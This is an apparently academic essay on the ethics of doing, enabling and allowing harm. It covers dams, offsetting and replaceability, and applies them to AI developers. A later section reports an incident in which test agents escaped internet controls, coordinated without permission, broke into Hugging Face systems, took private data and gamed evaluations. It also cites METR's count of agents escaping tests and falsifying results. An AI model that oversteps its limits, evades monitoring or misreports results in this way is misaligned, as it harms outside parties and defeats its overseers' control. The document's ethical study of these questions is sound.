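Persson doubts that anything justifies this intermediate status. A present-self focus, his term for giving special importance to what a person does now, would explain why the poisoner may not run anyone over, but not why she should warn her own victim ahead of five strangers. A self-other divide, his term for separating a person's own agency from everything outside it, would explain why she should warn her own victim first, but not why she must spare the person on the path, since she would be the killer whether she drove on or let the five drink.

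Persson also thinks that each idea is suspect in itself. He finds it mysterious that the present moment should matter so much, and he sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in people who worry more about their own violations of rights than about everybody else's. He also can't see why a spasm inside someone's body should differ morally from a cause outside it. Hanna adds that arguments that show letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm also tend to show that it is as bad as doing harm, and vice versa.

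Judith Jarvis Thomson and Fiona Woollard defend the focus on the present by pointing out that people control their current choices better than their past or future ones. But in another of Hanna's cases, both dangers come from the past. A woman started something last week that was about to kill five people. She has just pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. A second button would undo this, so that the five die and the one lives. Hanna thinks opponents of killing would presumably tell the woman to press it, because it would be odd to forbid her to start a lethal process and then let her leave it running. Unruh is less sure, since the five are now safe and pressing the second button would endanger them again. Either way, the woman can't work out which of her past actions to undo from the importance of present choices.

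Unruh proposes that letting oneself do harm is a way of allowing harm, with an extra reason against it. Someone who puts others at risk wrongs them, and so acquires special obligations to protect them. These obligations are strong enough to put the man with the teapot ahead of five strangers, but not to permit killing the person on the path. This answers the charge of self-indulgence well, because the poisoner would be acting on her victim's claim to her help and need not care about keeping her record clean.

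Hanna had considered this explanation and rejected it. He imagined a woman with a condition that will make her violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. She has not wronged anyone, and a charity could prevent much more harm with the same money, yet it seems that she should buy the drug. Unruh replies that people can also have obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong. A woman who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could save a life elsewhere.

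The poisoner does not have to be at fault, either. Suppose one of the tea drinkers had mislabeled a jar, and the poisoner mistook arsenic for sugar. Unruh thinks she should still help her own victims first once she finds out. The company in Own Dam therefore could not excuse itself by showing that its engineers met every standard of sixty years ago. The spasm is harder to fit into this account, and Unruh leaves open whether a twitch is something a person does.

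### Past emissions

Unruh argues that letting oneself do harm is common outside philosophy, above all where people's actions affect later generations. Rich countries have emitted carbon dioxide for many decades. If they do nothing about it now, people in the future will suffer from its effects, including more infectious disease. This has the structure of the teapot case, except that the poisoner has one afternoon in which to act and the countries have had many chances. (Unruh assumes that people can harm future generations despite the non-identity problem.)

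The comparison works only for an agent that can make a difference to the harm and still exists when the time comes to prevent it. One person's emissions presumably make no perceptible difference on their own, but those of the countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol do. Institutions can also last long enough. Unruh describes a city council that bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway years ago. If the council doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could persuade the council to replace them but doesn't try merely allows harm. Similarly, a government that funds coal-fired power stations will still be the same institution in fifty years, even though different people will run it.

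So even a country that emits nothing more still has to deal with what it emitted before. Likewise, the company in Own Dam keeps its obligation even though its founders are dead and it has stopped building dams. Someone born after 1990 might fairly object that she emitted nothing before then. Unruh could agree, because the obligation belongs to the country, but the objector will still pay for it through her taxes.

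How much the agent has to do depends on what will remove the danger. A warning is enough in the teapot case, since the man can simply leave his tea. The villagers below the old dam could respond to a warning only by abandoning their homes, so a company that only warned them would leave them to bear most of the burden of a danger it had created.

### When reducing one risk makes up for creating another

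The company might remove a different danger instead of the one it created. This is called offsetting, and a familiar example is planting trees to make up for a flight. Barry and Cullity (2022) argue in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* that pairing an action that creates too much risk with one that reduces risk by the same amount can sometimes make the whole course of conduct permissible.

In one of Barry and Cullity's examples, a man goes boating on a river. His boat releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. On the same trip, he runs a machine that removes 100 units of the toxin from the water. The townspeople are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home, so Barry and Cullity find nothing wrong with the risk he imposes.

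Other ways of offsetting a risk fail. As Berkey (2024) explains in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Barry and Cullity require a set of actions to pass when compared with several baselines. The obvious baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done none of them, and the boater passes that comparison. But if the town had already paid him to remove 100 units, he owed them that reduction anyway, so it belongs in the baseline and he can't also use it to excuse his boat trip.

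Barry and Cullity also deny that a boater can offset his own pollution by preventing somebody else's. Suppose he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes one himself. The river is as toxic as it would have been if he had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity compare it with how toxic it would have been if neither man had gone boating, so they count him as adding 100 units.

Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's rule is too strict. In his example, the river already contains 1,000 units, removing 100 costs $100, and Ned will stay at home for $50. If the man spends $100 on removal, both boats go out and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on removal, it ends up with 1,050. The townspeople would clearly prefer the second option, and it costs the man no more, but the rule forbids it and permits the first.

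Berkey proposes instead that the man must spend at least what it would cost to remove his own toxin, in whatever way leaves people safest. The man therefore can't use Ned's bad intentions as an excuse to spend less. If no machine could remove the toxin, Berkey would not let him go boating just because he had kept Ned at home. This seems right about the river, though it assumes the cost of removal is known.

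### The same people and different people

Suppose that in Build, the valley below the new dam already has an unstable hillside, with a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing within thirty years and killing all 1,000 villagers. The company has no duty to deal with the hillside but anchors it before filling the reservoir. Each villager now faces a 1 in 100 chance of drowning instead of a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a landslide, so everyone's prospects are the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is still 10.

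Now suppose the hillside is above a different valley, where 1,000 other people live. The company still adds 10 expected deaths and removes 10. But the risk of death rises from zero to 1 in 100 for the people below the dam, and falls from 1 in 100 to zero for those below the hillside. Someone who cares only about total expected deaths will treat the two examples alike. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity discuss a man called Greg who pollutes one river and cleans another, and they doubt that he can justify endangering one population by benefiting the other. The people below the dam could make the same objection to the company.

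Barry and Cullity wrote that paper in reply to Orri Stefansson, who thinks that people who offset their carbon emissions are all in Greg's position, because the people their emissions harm will not be the people their offsets help. They answer with a lottery in which the person whose number is drawn from a bag suffers some harm. Shaking the bag just before the draw will probably change who suffers, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer. Similarly, if someone removes as much carbon dioxide as they emit, at the right time, nobody can say in advance who will be better or worse off. The company's case is different, because it knows which valley lies below its dam.

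Delay can make an acceptable offset unacceptable. Suppose the company anchors the hillside above its own villagers ten years after filling the reservoir, and the risk of a landslide is spread evenly over thirty years. For the first ten years the villagers face both dangers, which adds about a third of a percentage point to each person's risk, or 3.3 expected deaths in all. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) makes a similar point against Luke Elson, who argues in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that moving climate harms from some people to others need not be unjust.

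For carbon, Barry and Cullity think the delay matters little. They start from John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions will shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Broome assumes the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, so if offsets lag a year behind emissions, only about a thousandth of the harm remains, or roughly four hours. That is probably tolerable for one person, but a delay of ten years out of thirty is not a small fraction.

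### Offsets and actual victims

All of this concerns risk before the outcome is known. Suppose the company does everything right, anchors the hillside above its own villagers in time, and the dam bursts anyway. In a similar case from Byrne, Annie fires a bullet into the air and then stops someone else from firing one. This leaves Ben, who is walking nearby, in no more danger overall, but Annie's bullet lands on his head and kills him. Byrne thinks Annie has clearly wronged Ben, and would have even if she had stopped the other person from firing four bullets.

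Byrne contrasts this with cases in which someone adds to a risk without killing anybody. If Annie gives a gunslinger a revolver with fewer chambers but also steals one of his bullets, so that Ben's chance of being shot stays at one in two, Byrne thinks she has not wronged Ben even if he dies. He compares such risks to money in a bank account. Once Annie has put in as much as she took out, nobody can trace a missing dollar to her, but a killing would still be hers. Byrne's reasoning suggests that a builder kills the people its dam drowns, so the company would have wronged the drowned villagers, though it may have been right to build when it did.

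The company would then owe compensation, as far as anyone can compensate the dead or their families. The anchored hillside doesn't count towards it. A promise of compensation also can't replace an offset, because it doesn't make the villagers any less likely to drown.

Byrne also denies that people can save up offsets. If Annie makes one gunslinger's revolver safer in the morning and another's more dangerous in the afternoon, she wrongs Ben when the second revolver kills him. By the afternoon, the danger she reduced has passed. Similarly, a company can't justify a new dam by pointing to a landslide it prevented last century.

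### A developer that funds safety research

Suppose an AI developer publishes its model's trained parameters for anyone to run or alter (an open-weight release), and hospitals use their own copies to set drug doses. The developer, which also funds a good deal of safety research, then discovers a fault that gives each of a million patients a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a fatal dose over the coming year, or 10 expected deaths in total. Doctors and machines stand between the developer and the patients, which may affect whether the developer is doing harm or only enabling it, but the danger comes from its own release either way.

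If Unruh is right, the developer has special obligations to these patients even if it tested the model carefully. It can't recall the copies, but it can tell the hospitals about the fault, publish a corrected version and help them install it. Suppose its budget will cover either this or a research project on other companies' models that would prevent 50 deaths. Hanna's verdict about the drowning strangers suggests that these patients come first. But his verdict about the mountain path limits what the developer may do for them. For example, it must not break into a hospital's computers and disable the faulty copies if that would also shut off somebody's ventilator.

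Research that leads to a correction for the fault helps remove the danger, so the developer can defend it without appealing to offsetting. The case for research that lowers other risks is more doubtful. If it made the same hospitals' infusion pumps safer, and so reduced the same patients' risk by 1 in 100,000 over the same year, it would leave nobody worse off ex ante. If the pumps were improved only after six months, about half the danger from the faulty model would already have passed, and the research couldn't offset that half. If the research instead made models safer in ten years, most of the people it helped would not be the patients the developer had put at risk, and the developer would be in Greg's position.

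On Barry and Cullity's view, a developer earns no credit for safety research it already owes. If it promised its investors or a government to spend a certain sum on safety, it is like the boater whom the town hired. It also earns no credit for paying a rival not to release a dangerous model, which is like paying Ned to stay at home. Berkey would give some credit for stopping the rival, but only if the developer spent at least as much as it would cost to remove the danger from its own model. Whether a careful developer may claim credit for displacing a careless one is a separate question about replaceability. Barry and Cullity judge risks by the evidence the agent can reasonably be expected to have, so a developer cannot count a benefit merely because it hopes its research will be useful.

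The developer might answer that 50 lives are worth more than 10, whoever is at risk. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, is somewhat sympathetic to this kind of reply. He thinks people's reasons to remedy their own wrongs can sometimes give way to doing more good elsewhere, such as by saving lives from malaria, particularly if the people they wronged are unjustly well off. By contrast, *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that we have stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity, because offsetting meets at least some of the duties we owe to particular people. Barry and Cullity likewise hold that someone who could do a thing without seriously endangering others can't justify doing it the dangerous way by spending what they save on helping other people.

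That seems the better view when the remedy takes little time or money and the patients have not agreed to the risk. If the developer could warn them with a few days' work, no amount of research on other models excuses its failure to do so. The case is less clear if correcting the fault would use up the whole budget and save 10 people, while the research would save thousands. Berkey's view could then support doing the research, but the developer would still owe the patients a warning and owe something to the family of anyone who received a fatal dose.

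## Harm that passes through other people or machines

In the case of the developer whose faulty model endangered a million patients, a hospital decides to use the model and a pump delivers the dose. Much of the harm that AI systems could cause would likewise reach people through somebody's decision to use the system or through something the system does on its own. Philosophers describe some of these cases as enabling harm, but they disagree about whether enabling is a way of doing harm, a way of allowing it, or neither. They have argued about this mainly using cases in which someone removes a barrier.

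### Taking away a barrier

A person jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter quickly puts up a free-standing net and runs off to help elsewhere. An enemy of the jumper then pulls the net away. Most people would say that the enemy killed the jumper, even though he didn't push anyone. They would say the same of someone who pulls the lever of a gallows while an innocent man stands on the trapdoor with a noose round his neck.

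Taking away help doesn't always seem like killing, though. A man has given his accountant full control of his money. He learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to give away 10% of the man's income to save lives in a remote, impoverished village, so he phones to stop the payment. This seems no worse than refusing to give the money in the first place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four positions on cases where someone removes a barrier to harm. Quinn and Bennett count every such removal as doing harm, because the victim suffers as a result of something the agent did. This fits the net and gallows cases, but it also means that the man who phones his accountant does harm, just as the enemy with the net does. So does a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others, though this looks more like letting the patient die.

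Samuel Rickless holds that removing a barrier only ever allows harm. He thinks people misjudge the net case because of the enemy's malice. If the firefighter or a passer-by moved the net away from one falling person to catch five others, Rickless says, he would merely be letting the one die. He treats the gallows differently, since nothing threatens the man on the trapdoor until someone pulls the lever, and whoever pulls it starts a deadly sequence rather than just ceasing to hold one back. Rickless needs this exception because many guns, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, fire when the trigger in effect removes a barrier, and no one thinks that shooting people is merely letting them die.

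McMahan wrote *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) partly to find out what determines whether people say "killing" or "letting die" when someone withdraws life-saving protection. He identifies three factors, which are whether the person who withdraws the protection also provided it, whether it needs anything more from them to keep working, and whether it is already in operation. Withdrawing it merely allows harm if that person provided it and it either needs more from them or has not yet begun to work. The accountant's client provided the money, and it had not reached anybody, so withdrawing it merely allows harm. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm by removing it. However, if the executioner owns the trapdoor, he is providing the support under the victim's feet and has to keep providing it, so by McMahan's test he might only be allowing the man to hang.

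The fourth position puts these cases in a category of their own. Matthew Hanser calls this category "preventing people from being saved". He thinks such prevention is morally the same as allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if what the victim needs does not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall speaks of denying people resources, and thinks that who has a right to the resource matters most. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use the word "enabling".

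Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their account with an example about Sue and a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it hits Bill, her action explains his injury, and a complete causal process links the two. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, there is no such action or process. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, there is an action but no complete process, because the cart was moving without her. Everybody agrees that Sue does harm when she pushes the cart, whatever she knew. People disagree about whether she does harm when she removes the rock, and they are more likely to say she does if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone.

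Barry and Øverland conclude that a person must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. With invented figures, Sue might have to give up £10,000 to avoid pushing the cart, £2,000 to avoid moving the rock, and £200 to put a rock in the way, if there were no other way to do so. They argue that doers and enablers both "give rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers as a consequence of their presence, movements or agency, and that doers usually have more control over whether this happens. A review of their book *Responding to Global Poverty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that how much cost a person gives rise to already depends on how they were causally involved, so cost can't explain why causal involvement matters. If the objection is right, the ranking may still be correct, but it would need a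 different defence.

Woollard also objects that removing a barrier can either do harm or allow it, depending on who owns the barrier, even when the physical process is the same. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car will stop it. Bob, who has a snakebite and must get to hospital, drives the car away. Woollard thinks this is permissible if the car is Bob's but not if it is Victor's, because removing property that Victor is using to protect himself does harm to him. By this reasoning, a company that tears down an embankment above a village does harm if the embankment belongs to the villagers, and allows harm if it belongs to the company. Woollard adds that allowing harm by an action is still morally different from allowing it by doing nothing, so her disagreement with Barry and Øverland is partly about how to use the word "allow".

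People can also enable harm by supplying the means. According to *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019), a rich country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people contributes to the harm by enabling it. Barry considers knowingly providing the means a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm. What AI developers do is closer to providing the means than to pulling away a net.

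### Acting through a machine

The dictator decides for himself to use the weapons, but an AI system can cause harm that nobody decided on, and then it is unclear whether anyone counts as doing that harm.

Quinn answers with the case of a man on a train who hopes to rescue five people in danger of death. The man sees someone trapped on the track. If he stopped the train to free that person, he would be too late to save the five. Quinn thinks that letting the train continue would be killing the person on the track, even though the man would only be sitting still. The man controls the train and wants it to keep going for the sake of the five, so Quinn attributes what it does to him. If the man let it run for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, Quinn would say that he had not killed anyone.

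Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), agrees that people can do harm through objects without moving, but thinks control and intention are the wrong test. If a man could use a stone to stop a log from rolling into his enemy, but leaves it alone because he wants his enemy hurt, he allows the harm rather than doing it. Quinn might answer that being able to stop a log is not the same as controlling it. A driver who is too scared to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend anything, yet if the car hits him, people will say that she hit him. Woollard thinks this is because people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body, and she accepts that this may be partly a convention.

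There is no settled convention for driverless cars, because nobody has the relation to them that a driver has to an ordinary car. Woollard thinks existing ideas about agency may not determine whether the designer, the owner or the user counts as doing what the car does. Society may have to decide, and it could even decide to treat the car itself as an agent. She rules out only the view that the constraint on doing harm does not apply. If a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and an innocent pedestrian is trapped in front of it, the car must stop.

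Some philosophers would say the car is more like an earthquake than a person. Talbot and his co-authors argue that acting for reasons requires consciousness, which machines lack for now. But they find it hard to see why building a machine to kill a particular woman would be less wrong than killing her directly. Frances Kamm argued in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human being can. So defences of the doctrine based on the victim, such as Quinn's claim that a person's body is his own, may apply to machines unchanged, while those based on the agent's point of view might not, because a machine may not have one.

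The doctrine also permits people to allow some harms, and Woollard thinks this permission weakens when a machine is involved. A person can refuse to risk their body for a stranger because the body is theirs. An empty driverless car has no such claim. Its programmers have to decide how it responds to emergencies anyway, and programming it to intervene requires no more of them than programming it not to, unless one is technically harder. A developer therefore can't justify stopping its model from warning a hospital about a dangerous prescription by saying that the model's time belongs to the model. The developer could object to the expense, but its claim to its money is weaker than a person's claim to their body.

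### A developer's acts, from training to withdrawal

The model that sets drug doses could cause a death in two ways. It could order a fatal dose for a patient while everyone is using it as intended, or it could help a man who asks how to poison his uncle for money.

Training the model creates the hazard, but normally nobody outside the company is exposed to it yet. That is changing, because developers now let models take actions on real computers during training. If a model in training got into a pharmacy's system and altered the doses, the developer would have started the sequence itself, with no other person's decision in between. The developer would be doing harm, as in the case of the flood from the new dam. The poisoner, by contrast, can use an unreleased model only if somebody steals it. In that case the developer has still enabled the murder on Barry and Øverland's test, because it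 made the model. But it has not knowingly given anyone the means, and its main failing is not protecting the model well enough from theft.

When the developer uses the model internally, its own staff choose the tasks and can stop the work at any time. This case is the closest to Quinn's train. If the company sees that the model is about to hurt somebody and lets it finish because the work is valuable, the company does harm. If the company never notices, it is more like the driver in the skid. An employee who uses the model to poison his uncle is acting for himself, and the company has only enabled him by giving him access. But the company does more than enable the harm when an employee hurts someone while carrying out its plans, because companies act through their staff.

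With hosted access, customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. If a fault in the model causes it to order a fatal dose, the developer is running the machine that makes the error. The developer's connection to the death is much like a carmaker's connection to a crash caused by faulty brakes. The hospital shares that connection if it let the model control the pumps without a pharmacist's check. In the poisoner's case, the developer supplies a means. Unlike an arms dealer, who parts with the weapon, the developer supplies its help again with each answer and could have set the model to refuse. Once the developer knows that people are using the model this way and does nothing, it is hard to distinguish from the country that sells arms to the dictator.

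A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't recall or control the copies, but it can still do harm through them, just as a person who pushes a boulder can do harm with it after losing control of it. If a hospital runs an unaltered copy as the developer intended, and the copy orders a fatal dose, the developer has done harm. If the hospital introduced the fault by retraining its copy, then the hospital has done the harm. Helping the poisoner still counts as enabling, although the developer now has to expect that some users will remove whatever makes the model refuse.

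Suppose the developer had filtered requests to its hosted model and then published the weights without the filter. The developer provided the filter and had to keep it running, so removing it merely allows harm under McMahan's test. The test has the same problem here as with the executioner who owns the trapdoor, since the developer also made the danger that the filter held back. Rickless's point about the gallows is the better guide, because the copies threatened nobody until the developer released them.

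A developer that hosts a faulty model is keeping it running, so leaving it in service is not simply an omission. A company that knows about the fatal doses and carries on for the sake of revenue, or even of other patients, is in the position of the man on the train. If it knows about a loophole that poisoners use, it continues to enable them with each new answer. If it has released the model's weights openly, it can only warn users and offer a correction. Failing to do that is letting oneself do harm, which carries the special obligations that Unruh describes.

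### What the classification depends on

The poisoner and the hospital both chose freely to use the model, so freedom alone can't explain the moral difference between their cases. The poisoner used what the developer offered in a plan to kill, whereas the hospital did not know about the fault and was not trying to hurt anyone. A choice like the poisoner's is a good reason to call the developer an enabler. That reason is weaker if the model's output persuaded him to commit the murder, because the model then partly caused his choice.

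An agent can do harm without being able to foresee it. Sue injures Bill when she pushes the cart even if she had no idea he was there, and a developer does harm through a fault it could not have discovered. What the agent knew affects whether the act was justified and whether the agent deserves blame. In cases of enabling, knowledge also seems to affect how the act is classified, as it did when Sue moved the rock. The classification may therefore already include a judgment about blame, a problem that hardly arose with the two dams.

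The control a developer keeps after a release determines which later failures to act it can be responsible for, but doesn't change what kind of act the release was. But a release that nobody can undo needs a better justification beforehand, because the developer won't be able to correct a mistake.

In the case of the fatal dose, it makes little difference whether the developer removed a safeguard or never built one, though removing one may seem worse. A developer that ships a model with no check on its doses does harm, like a builder who leaves the spillway out of a dam. It matters more who owns the safeguard. If the hospital has its own program that catches dangerous doses, and the developer's update disables it, the developer has taken away protection that belonged to the hospital, like the person who drives off in Victor's car.

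### Should users and deployers answer for most of it?

Many people in the software industry would place most of the responsibility on the people who use a tool rather than on its maker. The maker of a web browser or a calculator can't prevent every misuse, and neither can the maker of a general-purpose AI model. If makers were liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools. On this view, it would be better to regulate uses in places such as hospitals, where the potential for harm is greatest.

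Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, gives a more careful version. He founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code, but not for fraudulent sites built with it. He argues that, in the same way, an AI developer should be responsible for training, testing and release. Whoever builds the model into a product should be responsible for what the model can access and whether a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse. He would block an open-weight release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected one to be eventually.

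The reply is that companies can use talk of responsible users to avoid fixing their products. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. The assistants sound confident, but OpenAI's response to the problem is a small notice telling people to check important information. They question why teenagers can freely use an app that is misleading enough to need a warning. They don't excuse users altogether, and they think lawyers who cited invented material in court deserved their penalties.

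This reply works best against errors that a product's design makes likely. It applies less well to the poisoner, who isn't making a mistake. But Buytaert's own principle doesn't excuse the developer in the poisoner's case either. Publishing is the last decision that the developer of an open-weight model controls, and the developer controls it completely. Buytaert makes a comparison with bars, which in many US states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though the customer chose to drink.

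### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with one another without permission, broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had made only for internal research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) took part in the unsanctioned communication between 7 and 13 July.

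This was internal use, and the harm came from the models' own conduct. OpenAI described it as an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed". It is true that no human directed them, but the same holds for the movements of a skidding car. The models posed no threat to Hugging Face until OpenAI set them to work, so on Foot's account OpenAI initiated the sequence and did harm. Quinn's test gives a less clear result. OpenAI could have stopped the tests and wanted them to go on, but it did not know about the break-in, let alone want it to continue. Woollard's comparison with the driver fits better, though it relies on a convention that does not yet exist for companies and their agents.

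OpenAI would look more like an enabler if the agents had been responsible for their own choices. One of them did reason that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and then that the goal was still a solution to its task. But SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that outside investigators found the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The investigators also thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Unlike the poisoner, who has a plan of his own, an agent that breaks into a company to improve its score is pursuing the task OpenAI set it, in a way OpenAI did not want.

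OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After the agents' activity caused an outage, the company opened a security investigation on 5 July, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. OpenAI says that the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The signs pointed to agents escaping their test environments, not to an attack on Hugging Face, but a company that knows its agents are getting out has a reason to contain them even if it doesn't know where they will go. This does not settle whether OpenAI was legally negligent.

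The models were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on those products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do. That justifies letting a model attempt a difficult attack inside the test, but it is a weaker reason for going without a monitor that could have told staff when the attack left the test. Going without the monitor is like leaving out the spillway rather than pulling away the net, because OpenAI did not take anything away from Hugging Face.

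OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests, and connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. Its account therefore gives no sign that it knowingly let the agents continue the attack. However, much of the evidence about what staff knew earlier comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sightings in May and the start of the security investigation on 5 July both came before that period.

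### Many hands and unpredictable machines

If OpenAI's account is right, the people who saw the messages in May were not the people who restarted the tests in July. Perhaps no one had both the knowledge and the authority to prevent the attack. If so, it is hard to find anyone who deserves much of the blame.

Even a small share in a harm can still count. Barry imagines ten people who each put waste into a river, where the waste from any five would have been enough to kill a woman called Sally. None of them individually makes a difference to whether she dies, but Barry thinks all ten owe compensation, and he would not let any of them use the other nine as an excuse. But each polluter has done something plainly objectionable, whereas an engineer who wrote one sound component of a test system may have done nothing wrong.

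Barry is answering the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, who thinks groups can be responsible only if they have an internal structure and can act intentionally. A company meets even her stricter standard. It can decide who must hear about a warning and who may restart a test, and it can be to blame for deciding badly even if none of its staff is much to blame. The company's responsibility doesn't make all of its staff responsible. Barry holds that citizens share responsibility for a harmful policy if they support it, but not if they struggle against it. The same distinction ought to apply between people who pressed for a risky test and people who objected.

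Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that the unpredictability of autonomous machines creates a responsibility gap, because the machine can't be morally responsible and the people around it lack the control that responsibility requires. Christian List (2021) argues that the gap could be closed by building AI systems that make moral judgements and so count as responsible agents, much as corporations can. That might one day be possible, but holding an AI agent responsible would do little for Hugging Face, since the agent has no money to pay for the damage.

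Sven Nyholm, as Woollard explains, would close this gap by having people design machines so that someone can always adjust their settings or switch them off. The machine then works under supervision, and the supervisor answers for it, as the head of a team answers for its members. OpenAI's experience shows that this kind of supervision also requires someone to be watching. The company could have switched its agents off at any time, but for days it did not know that it had reason to.

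A developer may also know that acts of a certain kind happen without predicting a particular one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents escaping from tests, falsifying their results or doing things their users did not want. A developer that tests similar agents now can't say that an escape was unimaginable, even if it had no idea which system the agents would attack. That excuse is better for the first few incidents of a new kind, for which no one may be to blame. Even then, the developer may owe the victims compensation.

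Outsiders often can't tell whether an attack was unforeseeable or someone inside the company foresaw it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data. Without that access, outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

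## If someone else would build it anyway

Suppose a rival firm plans to build a dam above the second valley, with a 2 in 100 chance of bursting within thirty years and drowning the 1,000 villagers. If the company in Build put up a safer dam, with a 1 in 100 chance of the same disaster, the rival would drop its plan. The company's dam would add 10 expected deaths compared with no dam, but prevent 10 compared with the rival's dam.

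An AI developer can appeal to replaceability, the fact that someone else would have built the same system or a similar one if the developer hadn't. The developer might mean that it would not really be the one doing the harm. Or it might accept that it risks doing harm, but claim that the risk is justified because the alternative is worse.

### Killers with a backup

Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, counts against the idea that a replaceable agent does no harm. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death, as is standard practice among his colleagues. If he had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. If an agent merely allows a death whenever the victim would have died in his absence, then Franz merely allowed this one. But he plainly killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder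 adds that Hans's readiness to take over does not make Franz's act any less wrong.

Comparing Franz's conduct with something other than his absence doesn't fix the test. Shelly Kagan considered asking whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. But by that standard, someone who watches a woman drown when he could have saved her counts as doing harm, just like someone who holds her under, so the test no longer distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

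Howard-Snyder gave another counterexample to Bennett's test, which depends on whether most of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. Across the street, a second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Almost anything else he did would also have led to Victor's death, so Bennett's test puts him in the same category as a bystander who fails to help. Bennett answered that Victor would have died slightly later if Baxter had fired, so most of Sassan's options would not have led to a death at that exact time. But we can easily change the story so that Baxter would have fired at the same instant.

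Franz and Sassan are killers because of what actually happened, and neither Hans nor Baxter had any part in that. Likewise, if the company's dam bursts, the company has drowned the villagers, even if the rival's dam would have burst on the same night. Franz's case also casts doubt on the non-identity argument's premise that a choice wrongs someone only if it makes them worse off. Franz wronged his victim, even though the victim was no worse off than Hans would have left him.

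Sassan could also have shot Baxter, the other assassin, so Victor would have died anyway only if Sassan was unwilling to stop Baxter. Similarly, a developer that compares building a system with leaving it to a rival may be overlooking a third option, such as pressing for a law that would restrain them both.

### Lowering the total danger

Franz made nothing better by taking Hans's place, whereas the company says its dam would be safer than the rival's. Whether building it lowers the danger depends on what the rival does next. Suppose both firms could build, on separate streams that meet above the village. If both do and the dams fail independently, the chance that at least one bursts is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98 in 100.

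Let d be the chance that the company's entry makes the rival withdraw. If the company enters, the villagers' risk, in chances per 100, is d × 1 + (1 − d) × 2.98, or 2.98 − 1.98d. This is lower than the 2 in 100 they would face from the rival alone only if d is greater than 0.98/1.98, or about 49.5%. More generally, if the company's dam has a risk of c and the rival's has a risk of r, d must exceed c(1 − r) / [r(1 − c)]. For small risks this is close to c/r, so a company whose dam is half as risky as its rival's needs a roughly even chance of displacing the rival to lower the villagers' risk.

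The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chance of displacing the rival that entry requires |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5% |
| The company's dam is ten times as safe as the rival's (0.2 in 100) | 9.8% |
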